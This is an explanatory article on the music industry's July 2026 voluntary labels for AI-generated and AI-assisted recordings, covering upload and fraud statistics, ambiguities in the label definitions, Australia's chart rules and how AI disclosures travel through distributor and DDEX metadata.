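# The music industry's voluntary labels for AI-generated recordings (July 2026)

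## How recordings reach listeners and how AI entered the process

On 10 July 2026 eight music organisations announced two voluntary labels for recordings made with generative AI, which is software that produces new audio, text or images, often from a written prompt. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), a trade body for more than 8,000 record companies worldwide, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) led the group. The "AI-Generated" label is for recordings made entirely or mostly by AI, and the "AI-Assisted" label is for recordings that people substantially made, with AI supplying some elements. The organisations published suggested icons and high-level guidelines in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) and expected the labels to be available "in the near future". Artists and companies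 would choose whether to apply them, and each streaming service would decide whether to show them.

### Two kinds of property in one song

The AI labels cover only sound recordings. The law treats a song on a streaming service as two separate things, the composition (the melody and lyrics) and the sound recording (one fixed performance of that composition). Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and recorded it in the 1970s. Whitney Houston's 1992 version is a second recording of the same composition, with a different owner, and each play of it earns money for both Houston's side and Parton's.

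The labels would not tell a listener whether AI wrote a song, because IFPI and its partners left out lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art "at this point". A recording of a human singer performing lyrics that a chatbot wrote needs neither label, while an AI voice singing a song that a person wrote would call for "AI-Generated". Apple Music's disclosure tags for record companies, which came four months earlier, have separate categories for the track, the composition, the artwork and the video, as Pulse Nigeria's *Apple Music Will Start Adding Labels to AI-Generated Songs* explains.

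### From the studio to the service

An artist with a recording contract hands the finished recording to a record company, which delivers it to the streaming services. An artist without one can use a distributor such as DistroKid or CD Baby, which delivers independent musicians' recordings to the services. In both cases the service receives an audio file and metadata such as the title, the credits and the "explicit" marker. Because the service was not present at the recording, it can tell how the recording was made only from what the supplier declared or what it can work out from the sound.

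Money travels back along the same route. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* reports that Spotify pays rights holders rather than paying artists directly. The rights holders are usually record companies, distributors and the collecting societies that gather royalties for songwriters, and how much the artist receives depends on the artist's agreement with them.

### The shared royalty pool

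Spotify sets aside roughly two-thirds of its music revenue for royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. Out of every $100 from subscriptions and advertising, about $53 goes to the owners of recordings and $13 to the owners of songs. Spotify divides the money by "streamshare", each rights holder's share of all the streams in a given month, and says every major service does the same. A stream on the large services therefore has no fixed price. MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally* puts Spotify's payments for 2025 at more than $11 billion.

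A holder with *n* of the month's *N* streams therefore receives *n*/*N* of the pool. Suppose the pool is $1 million, listeners play 100 million streams, and one record company's recordings account for 1 million of them. The company receives $10,000. Now suppose bots play a different set of tracks 5 million times. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the pool is still $1 million, but the total is now 105 million streams and the company's share falls to $9,524. Every other rights holder loses the same proportion, and the combined loss of $47,619 goes to the owner of the tracks the bots played.

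Tracks that nobody plays take nothing from this pool, but uploads do harm indirectly. Spotify argued in September 2025 that mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks can "dilute the royalty pool" and draw attention away from other artists, and that AI tools make all of these easier. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* describes one tactic, which is to upload tracks just over 30 seconds long so that each play counts for royalties. Having many cheaply made tracks probably also helps a fraudster hide, since a million fake plays are harder to notice across ten thousand tracks than on one.

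### What AI music tools do

Suno and Udio are two of the most widely used AI music generators. A user types a description of a song, such as its genre, mood and subject, and the software returns a complete track with singing and accompaniment. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they’re AI generated* (2026) describes the results as professional-sounding songs that a musical novice can make in seconds.

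Older studio software works on something a person has already done. Pitch correction software, such as Auto-Tune, shifts the off-pitch notes in a recorded vocal. A synthesiser makes an artificial sound, but a player or programmer chooses the notes. An AI generator such as Suno can produce the notes, voice, timing and words all at once, from as little as one sentence of instructions.

Musicians also use generative AI for single parts of recordings that are otherwise their own, so the line between human and AI recordings is not always clear in practice. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, told investors in February 2026 that Spotify should not decide whether a musician may use an electric guitar, a synthesiser or AI, and called "a bit of AI" the more complicated question. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, which reports these remarks, also reports that wholly synthetic tracks arrive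 through the same distributors that independent artists use, with the same metadata fields and the same right to earn royalties.

Some of these tracks find an audience. In autumn 2025, "Walk My Walk", by a fictional cowboy singer called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. According to PYMNTS, the act's creator never came forward, and Breaking Rust drew more than 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, which listed it as a verified artist. Also in 2025, according to Fortune, a fake band called the Velvet Sundown prompted a public argument about transparency when its streams rose sharply.

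### How much AI music arrives

The longest series of figures comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used its own software since January 2025 to detect AI-generated audio in new deliveries. Deezer counts only tracks it judges to be fully AI-generated, whereas the "AI-Generated" label also covers tracks with an AI lead vocal over instruments played by people.

In their announcement, the eight organisations cited Deezer's figure for April 2026, 44% of new deliveries. That is close to 75,000 tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. Eleven days later, Deezer published a higher figure in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The October count in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) is about level with that figure. The earlier points below come from Deezer's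 *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), PYMNTS, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026).

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new deliveries to Deezer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | PYMNTS; The Next Web |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% | Deezer |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | about 39% | PYMNTS |
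| April 2026 | close to 75,000 | over 44% | Music Business Worldwide |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | Deezer |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

The Next Web reported that AI tracks made up more than half of uploads for all of June, but Deezer's notes support that share only for peak days. The average for the month was probably near half.

Dividing the daily counts by the shares gives a rough figure for everything else that Deezer receives, and it hardly moves: between about 75,000 and 95,000 tracks a day at each of these dates. So the AI tracks seem to have come on top of the ordinary supply of new music, with little sign so far that they have replaced it. (The figures are rounded, and any AI track that the software misses ends up on the human side.)

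Deezer's running total is harder to reconcile with the daily counts. Wendel reports that Deezer detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer counted 13.4 million in 2025, and even 90,000 a day through the first eight months of 2026 would bring the total to only about 35 million. Rescanning older tracks with better software could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

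Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, told Billboard in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks arriving there were "100% AI". AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reports that Apple had also built software to identify such tracks. Deezer has a commercial reason to publicise the problem, since it licenses its detector to other companies, but Apple's separate estimate makes it less likely that Deezer's numbers merely reflect one company's method or marketing.

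Spotify's public numbers are about removals. McNeal (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had taken more than 50 million "slop" and spam tracks out of its recommendations over the past year and deleted more than 75 million spam tracks altogether. In September 2025, Spotify had given the same 75 million figure for the previous twelve months. Neither count separates AI music from other spam, so they don't measure how much AI music Spotify receives.

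### Why so little of it gets played

Schusser said AI music made up less than 0.5% of usage on Apple Music. A month later, Apple told the industry in a letter that the share was "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. On Deezer, AI music accounts for between 1% and 3% of streams.

AI tracks make up a third or a half of uploads but only about one percent of listening, partly because the two shares are measured differently. The upload share compares AI tracks with other tracks that arrived on the same day, while the listening share compares them with the whole catalogue, including decades of familiar records. New music of any kind would have a smaller share on the second measure. An upload also counts even if nobody plays it, and an uploader loses little on an unplayed track that cost almost nothing to make. Deezer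 announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks that had gone six months without a stream, which suggests that there are many of them.

The services' own choices account for more of the low share. Deezer attributes it to excluding every detected AI track from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Spotify announced in August 2026 that it would by default stop recommending "AI Personas", its term for artist profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. AppleInsider also attributes the low share to how listeners discover music, which is through artists they know about, cultural relevance and promotion, none of which an anonymous track has.

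The listening share is therefore a poor measure of what people would choose if the services treated all tracks alike, especially on Deezer, where the share partly reflects the company's policy.

AI-generated tracks can also reach many listeners while accounting for a small share of listening. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These people were moving from other services and may not be typical, and one track in a library of hundreds adds very little to anybody's streams. Still, the figure means that labelling is relevant to many more people than those who seek out AI music.

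### How much of the playing is fake

Some of AI music's small share of streams comes from stream manipulation, which Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* defines as any method of raising play counts through bots, fake accounts or other prohibited means. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI music on Deezer make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

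Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading such tracks. The 85% figure does not establish this by itself, because it is a share of streams, not of tracks or uploaders. Bots playing a few thousand tracks heavily could produce most of the fake streams, while millions of other tracks, uploaded for whatever reason, go unplayed.

AI music does not account for most streaming fraud either. If it receives 3% of all streams, the top of Deezer's range, and 85% of those are fake, then fake plays of AI music make up about 2.6% of all streams. That is about a third of the 8% that Deezer found fraudulent overall. This bound is rough because the 3% is a 2026 figure and the others are for 2025, but it suggests that at least two-thirds of the fake plays on Deezer went to tracks that its software did not class as fully AI-generated.

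Fraud costs other musicians less when a service catches more of it. Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it finds from the royalty calculation, and says AI music therefore has a minimal effect on human artists' royalties there. Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams of all kinds in 2025 and returned the money to the royalty pool. *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year* (Ross, 2026) cites an estimate that these streams were worth $17 million, a little under a cent each. Apple also fines those responsible, and 9to5Mac reports that in February 2026 Apple doubled the fines to between 10% and 50% of the sum involved.

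Forecasts of the wider damage are much larger. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Genuine plays of AI music make up well under 1% of streams on the two services that publish figures. Losses as large as the study forecasts would therefore occur only if people listened to far more AI music than they did in 2026, or if it replaced paid human work outside streaming.

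## What "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" mean

The July 2026 labels depend on who or what performed a recording, not on who wrote the song. The eight organisations set out this test in a few lines of "high-level guidelines", which are clear for many recordings but don't define several important words.

### The definitions and the icons

IFPI and its partners apply "AI-Generated" to a recording if generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". They give three examples:

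- AI generated the lead vocal, or
- AI generated a key instrumental performance, or
- the music came entirely from a prompt.

"AI-Assisted" describes a recording that humans "substantially" created and that "expresses human creativity", but in which generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". The definition also requires that humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

Music Business Worldwide describes the suggested icons as a black tile with "AI" in white capitals for "AI-Generated" and a white tile with "ai" in lower case for "AI-Assisted". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares them to the parental advisory sticker, which has marked recordings with explicit lyrics for more than 35 years. The sticker has its meaning written on it, but the two AI icons differ only in colour and letter case, so a listener who sees only the lower-case one probably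 won't guess that it means less AI was used. A service could solve this by printing the full names beside the icons.

### Why songwriting is left out

The labels' omission of songwriting soon drew criticism. In *AI Labeling*, Schmahl finds the gap hard to justify in a scheme whose purpose is transparency. AI tools can already produce sheet music, so musicians could perform a piece written entirely by AI and release the recording without a label.

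In a Hypebot opinion piece, *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), Steve Canfield argues that the industry set a standard for AI performances because they can be checked. Detection software can find the traces they leave in the sound, but nothing in a chord progression or a verse shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

This can't be the full explanation. The labels depend on what artists and companies declare, and a songwriter can declare the use of a chatbot as easily as a producer can declare an AI voice. Canfield himself points out that Apple Music's earlier tag for compositions covers AI-generated lyrics. Cover art and videos are outside the scheme too, although software can look for signs of AI in images. The reason may simply be that most of the eight organisations deal with recordings. Songwriting has its own trade bodies, and Schmahl notes that the music industry's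 announcements did not mention them.

Some songwriters' collecting societies have a very different rule for AI. According to Hypebot, ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN told writers not to register works that AI wrote entirely, but they accept works that AI wrote in part. A song with a human chorus and AI verses can therefore earn songwriting royalties as usual, and the recording needs no label if people sing and play it.

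### One AI part is enough

The three examples of "AI-Generated" are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough for the label. A track with an AI lead vocal is "AI-Generated" even if people play all the instruments, and so is a track with a human singer and an AI-generated key instrumental part.

Suppose that either humans or AI supply the lead vocal, and either humans or AI supply the main instruments. Three of the four combinations lead to "AI-Generated", and a track can be "AI-Assisted" only if humans supply both. The third example, music that comes entirely from a prompt, adds almost nothing to the other two, because such a track nearly always has an AI lead vocal or an AI main instrument.

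In the same announcement, IFPI and its partners summarised the labels as a way to separate "wholly AI recordings" from those in which human artists used AI "in limited ways". Only one of the three "AI-Generated" combinations is wholly AI. A recording of a human band with an AI singer fits neither category, because it is not wholly AI and an AI lead vocal is hardly a limited use. The definition classes it as "AI-Generated", but a listener who has read only the summary will take the capital-letter icon to mean that nobody sang or played on the track, even when someone did.

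The general definition can also conflict with its own examples. In an eight-minute jazz recording where people play throughout and an AI voice sings for thirty seconds, humans would have made the primary portion of the creative elements by any ordinary measure. But the AI voice would be the lead vocal because it is the only voice on the track, so the first example would apply. The examples probably prevail, because IFPI introduced them as things that the definition "would include". The guidelines don't cover a duet between a human and an AI singer, where one lead vocal meets the condition for "AI-Assisted" and the other does not.

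### "Key" and "primary" instruments

A track is "AI-Generated" if AI plays a "key" instrument, and "AI-Assisted" only if humans play the "primary" instruments. Unless "key" and "primary" mean the same thing, some tracks will fit both labels and others neither.

A track could meet the conditions for both labels or for neither. In a pop song with piano, bass and drums throughout and a saxophone only for a memorable solo, an AI-generated solo could well count as a key performance, which would make the track "AI-Generated". But the saxophone is arguably not a primary instrument, so the track would also meet the condition for "AI-Assisted". If instead a person played the solo and AI played the bass throughout, the bass could be a primary instrument without its part being a key performance, and the track would get neither label. The organisations most likely meant "key" and "primary" as synonyms,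 but they did not say so.

A good deal of recorded music doesn't involve performing an instrument in the usual sense. An electronic producer, for example, may enter every drum hit and synthesiser note with a mouse. If that producer adds one AI backing voice, the track doesn't qualify as "AI-Assisted" under a literal reading, because no human performed the primary instruments. An instrumental piece raises another problem, because it has no lead vocal for a human to perform. The organisations presumably meant the condition to keep AI out of the leading parts, not to require that somebody played them live.

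### How Australia's chart compiler reads the definitions

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which compiles Australia's official charts, has published the most detailed reading of the definitions. ARIA backed the labels on the day they were announced. On 25 August 2026, ARIA (2026) said that it would use the July definitions to keep "AI-Generated" recordings off its charts while continuing to admit "AI-Assisted" ones. Its published answers to common questions apply only to the Australian charts, but they show how one supporter of the labels interprets details that the definitions leave out.

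ARIA sorts recordings into three groups. As in the July text, it classes a recording as AI-generated if it has an AI lead vocal or an AI key instrumental performance. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* quotes ARIA as treating an AI lead vocal "the same as any key instrumental component of a song", and the word "any" suggests that one key instrumental component is enough.

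ARIA gives examples of AI-assisted recordings that the July text lacks, such as a track with AI backing vocals or one on which AI plays some of the less important instruments. A tool may also substantially alter a person's performance, for instance by converting a singer's voice into another voice or into the sound of an instrument.

ARIA's last group covers AI use too minor to matter. The group includes mastering (the final adjustment of a finished track's sound), stem separation (splitting a recording into its voices and instruments), AI drum machines, short AI samples in the background, and AI-made instrument sounds that a person then plays. ARIA's test is whether anyone would normally disclose the same job if another automatic tool had done it. The July guidelines have no equivalent group.

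That test gives a workable meaning to "expressive elements", which the July text does not define. An AI tool that evens out a track's volume needs no disclosure, because nobody credits the software that does this. An AI backing singer does need a label, because a human backing singer normally gets a credit.

The test works less well for drums. ARIA allows AI drum machines, presumably because musicians have used drum machines for decades without announcing it. But in dance music, the drums are often the most important instrument. If an AI tool generates the whole drum part of such a track, ARIA's examples both allow it as the work of an AI drum machine and bar it from the charts as a key instrumental performance. ARIA could separate the two cases by asking whether a person chose the rhythm, but neither its examples nor the July guidelines include such a rule.

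ARIA also departs from the July text, though it says it applies the same definitions. It requires that humans created an AI-assisted recording "almost entirely" and used AI only "in a minor way", whereas the July text requires "substantially" and doesn't limit AI to minor uses. For example, a singer with a guitar might release a track that also has AI-generated strings, brass and choir. If the guitar is the only primary instrument, the track qualifies as "AI-Assisted" under the July definition, but probably not under ARIA's, because that much AI accompaniment is more than a minor use.

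The other difference is in songwriting. Fortune (2026) quotes an ARIA statement that a track is eligible only if "humans wrote the song" and performed its leading parts. The July labels don't depend on who wrote the song, so a recording could carry no AI label and still not meet ARIA's conditions.

### Hard cases

The table gives the likely label for seven kinds of recording and the words in the July announcement that point to it.

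| Recording | Likely label | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A human sings over an AI backing track | AI-Generated | "Key instrumental performance generated by AI" |
| An AI voice sings lyrics that a human wrote | AI-Generated | "Lead vocal performance generated by AI" |
| Software converts a human vocal into another voice | Unclear; AI-Assisted by ARIA's reading | "generated by AI" against "Humans performed" |
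| Humans perform a song that AI wrote | None | "does not cover" lyrics or composition |
| Software separates an old voice from a noisy tape | Probably none | "generative AI" |
| Humans perform everything except one AI backing harmony | AI-Assisted | "some expressive elements" |
| A producer builds an instrumental from AI loops | Usually AI-Generated | "Key instrumental performance generated by AI" |

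**A human singer over an AI backing track.** Under the example about instruments, this recording is "AI-Generated". On the general definition alone, the singer could argue that the "primary portion" was human, because many listeners would say that the voice matters most in a song. Writing out every note that the AI instruments play would not change the label, because the scheme does not cover composition. The singer might avoid the label only if the backing were so sparse that no part of it counted as "key".

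Xania Monet is an AI-driven artist who charted on Billboard and attracted a $3 million record deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into recordings. The AI lead vocal makes the tracks "AI-Generated", regardless of who wrote the lyrics.

A cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" is an even clearer example, since the song existed decades before the tools did. The cover's producer, Josh Fawaz, updated the track's Spotify description to state that AI generated the vocals and drums, according to Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts* (2026). The vocals alone are enough for the recording to count as "AI-Generated". The cover peaked at number two on ARIA's Australian singles chart in May 2026, and Fortune reports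 that it spent 16 weeks in the top 20.

A Swedish dispute from before the labels existed shows why it helps to leave songwriting out of the test. In January 2026 IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by Jacub, an AI artist, from the national chart because it judged the track to be mainly AI-generated. Hypebot reports that the people behind the song replied that human songwriters, producers and creators had made it through a "human-driven creative process". That defence is relevant under a vague standard such as "mainly AI-generated", but mostly irrelevant under the July definitions, because the label would depend on whether AI generated the lead vocal or a key instrumental part.

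Voice conversion software takes a recording of a person singing and changes its tone to that of a different voice, while keeping the singer's tune, timing and emphasis. The wording of both the "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels seems to apply to the result, since a human performed the lead vocal and AI generated the sound that listeners hear.

HAVEN's dance track "I Run" raised this problem in 2025. Harrison Walker, one of its producers, said that the vocal was his own voice, transformed by Suno. Under ARIA's reading, such a track would be "AI-Assisted", because ARIA counts the use of a voice-to-voice tool on a human performance as a material change to that performance. The case is harder when a generator uses an uploaded vocal only as a rough guide and generates a new version of the line, with different phrasing and ornaments. At some point the result is a new AI performance, but neither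 ARIA nor the eight organisations say where that point is.

HAVEN later released "I Run" again with a new human vocal. The labels apply to individual recordings, so the two versions could carry different labels, or the second could carry none. According to Interspace Music's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026), ARIA's charts similarly treat a version in which people have replaced the AI parts as a new recording, which does not inherit the old one's chart history.

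A recording of humans performing a song needs no label, even if AI wrote all of the words, melody and chords. Schmahl reports that the BVMI, the German record industry's trade body, interprets the scheme this way for lyrics.

For "Now and Then", which the Beatles released in 2023, engineers used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on a home recording he made in the 1970s. Lennon sang every word, and the software isolated a performance that already existed, though news reports often called it an AI song. The labels apply only to generative AI, so the song would probably need neither label. ARIA's exemption for stem separation leads to the same result. The answer could change if restoration software filled in words or notes missing from a damaged tape, because that sound would be new. A few invented syllables would probably make the track "AI-Assisted".

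Both the July text and ARIA's examples suggest that a recording with one AI backing harmony is "AI-Assisted". The July definition has no lower limit, so a single harmony in one chorus qualifies, as does an AI choir that sings throughout. ARIA's exemption for short background samples makes this slightly less clear, since two seconds of AI harmony could be either a backing vocal or a short sample.

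**An instrumental made from AI loops.** A loop is a short passage that a producer repeats and layers. If AI generated the track's main loops, they seem to count as key instrumental performances, which makes the track "AI-Generated". Selecting, cutting up and arranging the loops is creative work by the producer, and the general definition includes "creative elements" without limiting them to performance. However, the arrangement of notes is ordinarily part of the composition, which the scheme excludes. Interspace Music notes that ARIA also keeps a track in the AI-generated group even if a human mixed or mastered it. If the producer used AI only for a faint texture behind synthesisers that a person programmed, the track would be "AI-Assisted" or, on ARIA's reading, would need no disclosure.

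### What a missing label means

The absence of an icon isn't evidence that people made a recording. AI may have written the song, or done technical work that doesn't count as expressive. The supplier may not have declared the AI use, the service may not show the labels, or the recording may be older than the scheme. The organisations proposed no icon for human-made music, so a track made without any AI looks the same as one with no declaration.

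A rough count shows how much information the labels compress. Divide a song into six parts: lead vocal, main instruments, backing vocals, other instruments, lyrics and composition. If either humans or AI can supply each part, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Reading both "key" and "primary" as "main", and assuming that everyone declares AI use honestly, they sort as follows:

| Label | Combinations | What they have in common |
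|---|---|---|
| AI-Generated | 48 | AI supplies the lead vocal, the main instruments or both |
| AI-Assisted | 12 | Humans supply both of those, and AI supplies backing vocals, other instruments or both |
| None | 4 | Humans perform everything; AI may have written the lyrics, the composition, both or neither |

The count includes rare and common combinations equally, so it doesn't show how many real tracks would get each label. Many of the 48 combinations probably matter little, because people who use a song generator usually take the entire song from it. But even if everyone labels their music honestly, a listener who sees no icon can't tell an entirely human song from one that AI wrote.

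### Are two categories enough?

Venable's *We Need a Taxonomy* (2026), an article from a US law firm that discusses AI labels in general, calls a label with only two settings, "AI" and "Not AI", too crude for music. A song has many layers, and AI may have helped with any of them, from the first idea to the final mix. The article sorts AI music tools into five groups by what they do:

- Assistive tools strengthen work that a person is doing, such as editing or restoration.
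- Generative tools make new musical material, from a drum fill to a complete track.
- Substitution tools replace an existing product, such as background library music.
- Simulation tools imitate particular voices, styles or performers.
- Infrastructure tools detect, label, license or pay for music.

Venable accepts that these groups overlap. A clone of a famous voice on a cheap advertising track would involve generation, simulation and substitution at once. The groups also describe tools, so they could not simply replace labels on recordings. But the list captures differences that the July labels miss. "AI-Generated" covers an invented voice, a copy of a living singer made without permission, and a copy that the singer approved. Whether the singer approved the copy matters more to the singer, and probably to many fans, than whether the track uses AI.

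Venable prefers disclosures that describe how AI was involved. A line such as "AI lead vocal, human band" would distinguish most of the combinations that the July labels group together. It would also require less judgement, because a producer usually knows whether AI generated the lead vocal, but has to decide what matters most in a recording to say whether AI made the "primary portion" of its creative elements. Apple's separate tags for track and composition provide some of this detail.

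The objection that "AI-Assisted" is too broad arises because the label has no lower limit. The lower-case icon would appear both on a track with one AI harmony and on a track where AI supplied everything behind the singer and the main instruments. If musicians come to use AI for small parts as routinely as they use pitch correction, honest disclosure would put the icon on a large share of new music, and listeners would learn little from it. Artists who used AI once, for a few seconds, might also resent getting the same mark as heavy users. ARIA's exemption for negligible uses partly addresses these problems, and the eight organisations could adopt a similar one without adding a category.

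"AI-Generated" is arguably too broad as well. A third label could separate recordings that combine human and AI leading parts from recordings with no human performance, which would bring the scheme closer to the backers' phrase "wholly AI recordings". But it would also create a second boundary to argue over, because someone would have to decide whether a human handclap or one line of human backing vocals is enough to move a track out of the wholly AI group.

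The heads of IFPI and the RIAA, Vikki Oakley and Mitch Glazier, defended the simple design in a joint statement on the day of the announcement. They called the labels "immediately understandable and easily scalable", acknowledged that artists use AI in many ways, and said they expected to offer fans more information as labelling spreads and the technology changes. They did not say what that information would be or when they would offer it.

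The case for a simple icon is fairly strong. A mark beside a song title on a phone has room for one or two distinctions, and suppliers who deliver tens of thousands of tracks a day would have to make another decision for every extra category. A service could also combine the two approaches by showing a simple icon in the track list and a fuller description in the credits. But the icon can stay simple even if "key", "primary" and "expressive" are defined. A page of worked examples would make the two labels easier to apply without changing what listeners see.

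The missing definitions matter more now that chart compilers have begun to use the same distinction. In July 2026, eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed that charts should admit AI-assisted tracks and exclude wholly AI-generated ones. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) notes that the companies described an acceptable track only as "substantially human made" and that where to draw the line is still much debated. According to Information Age, ARIA defines the same phrase to mean that human creative input is "the primary driver of the work". This definition doesn't settle where the line falls, because people can disagree about what drives a piece of music.

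In Australia, an artist whose recording ARIA excludes can submit evidence of how people made it, and disputes can go to ARIA's chart committee and then to its board. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that it might be "quite difficult" to show that a song has passed some threshold of AI input. If the committee publishes its reasons, its decisions could gradually settle what "key" and "primary" mean. The eight organisations did not name a body to settle disputes over the labels themselves.

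## How a label travels from the studio to the screen

A streaming service can show an AI icon beside a track only if a supplier has sent it the information behind the icon. IFPI and its partners described their icons as "supported by metadata and related delivery systems", but did not publish a data format for the two labels. The industry already had a format for AI use in general. Khan (2025) reported in *Spotify introduces new measures to address AI abuse, boost transparency*, for the news agency AFP, that since early 2025 a track's metadata could state whether AI made all, part or none of it. Several parties handle that information in turn, and some of it can be lost at each stage.

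Suppose an independent singer releases a single. She wrote the song, sings it and plays guitar, and a friend plays bass. A generative AI tool made the drum part, and an image generator made the cover.

### In the studio

At first, only the singer and her producer know that AI made the drums. They work in a digital audio workstation, the software musicians use to record, edit and mix. The session file often holds the best evidence of where each part came from.

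Venable's *The Infrastructure Challenge* (2026) argues that music production software should record AI use as people make the music, so that nobody has to work it out later from the finished audio. The record could include the AI model, the kind of contribution, the consent of anyone whose voice the AI imitates, and any changes people made afterwards. DDEX, the standards body whose formats carry data between music companies, already has a format called Recording Information Notification for studio credits and session details. Venable notes that the industry would still have to agree on which AI details to capture and how to express them.

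Without such a record, disclosure depends on what people know and remember. If the producer bought the drum part from somebody else, neither the producer nor the singer might know that AI generated it. The person who fills in the release form may be a manager or record company employee who was never in the studio.

### On the distributor's form

The singer next uploads the track to a distributor and declares the AI use on its form. Distributors word the question differently. Offstep asks for the level of AI involvement in each track. Its *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation* warns creators that Offstep may compare their answer with an automated analysis.

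LabelGrid, another distributor, asks separately about the sound recording, the composition and the artwork. LabelGrid's *XML reference* lists four possible answers and the value that LabelGrid sends on to the services for each:

| Answer on the form | Value sent |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| A little help from AI | Partly |
| AI made substantial parts | Partly |
| AI made everything | All |

The singer would probably choose the third answer for the recording, the first for the composition and the fourth for the cover. Her recording then gets the value "Partly", the same value it would get if AI had helped only a little. LabelGrid distinguishes minor from material use, but the services that receive this value can't tell which one it refers to.

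For customers who import data files, LabelGrid's *Track metadata* lists only None, Some and All as answers to the question about audio, so the supplier has to simplify the answer before LabelGrid receives it.

The July labels depend mainly on whether AI supplied a leading part, and the distributor needs the credits to tell. Neither the four answers nor the three are enough to determine which label applies, because they show how much AI a recording contains.

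### In the delivery message

The distributor puts the singer's answers in a file that accompanies the audio. The file usually follows DDEX's Electronic Release Notification (ERN) format, which record companies and distributors use to send services the details of a release and the terms on which those services can offer it. DDEX (2025) said in a statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization that the format is used worldwide.

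Version 4.3.1 introduced the AI fields. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, a supplier can use them to communicate that a generative AI tool made a recording, or a single contribution to it, "fully or in part". Version 4.3.2, the current one, changed only an unrelated field for brands. LabelGrid's guide gives the field names and permitted values:

| Field | What it describes | Permitted values |
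|---|---|---|
| ContainsAI | A recording, a cover image or a whole release | None, Partly, All |
| AiContribution | One credited contribution, such as production | None, Partly, All |
| SpecialContributor | A contribution entirely by AI, in place of a person's name | GenerativeAI |

The AI label has no percentage and no space for an explanation. "Partly" covers both a song with one AI-generated harmony and a song in which a human plays only the tambourine.

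The credits hold more detail. The singer's vocal credit would have the value "None", and the drum credit would name "GenerativeAI" as the contributor, with the value "All". LabelGrid never gives a named person a value above "Partly". A singer whose voice went through conversion software, as on HAVEN's "I Run", could therefore keep the vocal credit with the value "Partly". The July definitions have no middle option for a lead vocal.

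LabelGrid's rules for combining the values can be misleading, though. LabelGrid gives the whole release the highest value assigned to any track or to the artwork. The singer's cover art is entirely AI-generated, so her single gets "All", although people wrote the song and performed most of it. If a service showed this value on the release page, her single would look as if it came from a song generator.

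LabelGrid also gives each track the higher of its recording and composition values. If a band plays a song that AI wrote entirely, the track's value is "All", even though no AI performed on it. According to DDEX's release notes, the field describes how the *recording* was made, so another distributor could reasonably send "None" for the same track. The labels lack what Venable calls "semantic interoperability", where a term keeps its meaning as it moves between companies.

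A message can also lack the AI fields altogether. LabelGrid warns that they do not exist in the original version 4.3, and YouTube lists support for versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3. If YouTube means only the original 4.3, a distributor cannot include the AI values in the standard file. But "4.3" may also include later revisions, and YouTube may collect the information in some other way.

DDEX says on its page about current initiatives that the fields signal the amount of AI at "for now, a very simple level". It also reports continuing discussions about how to get information on AI use to consumers.

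### What Spotify shows

In September 2025 Spotify promised to display the AI information that suppliers send through the DDEX standard. It named 19 companies, mostly distributors, that were working with it on the standard, including DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe. Spotify argued at the time that the industry should not have to sort every song into "is AI" or "not AI", and it chose to put the information in the credits.

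Spotify began publicly testing the first version, called AI Credits, on 16 April 2026. The test started with artists who use DistroKid, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. Artists can declare AI use in roles such as lyrics, vocals, instrumental performance and production. Listeners can see these declarations in the song credits or the "Now Playing" view of the mobile app. They do not appear on artist profiles or as a label on the track, according to Spotify's guidance for artists.

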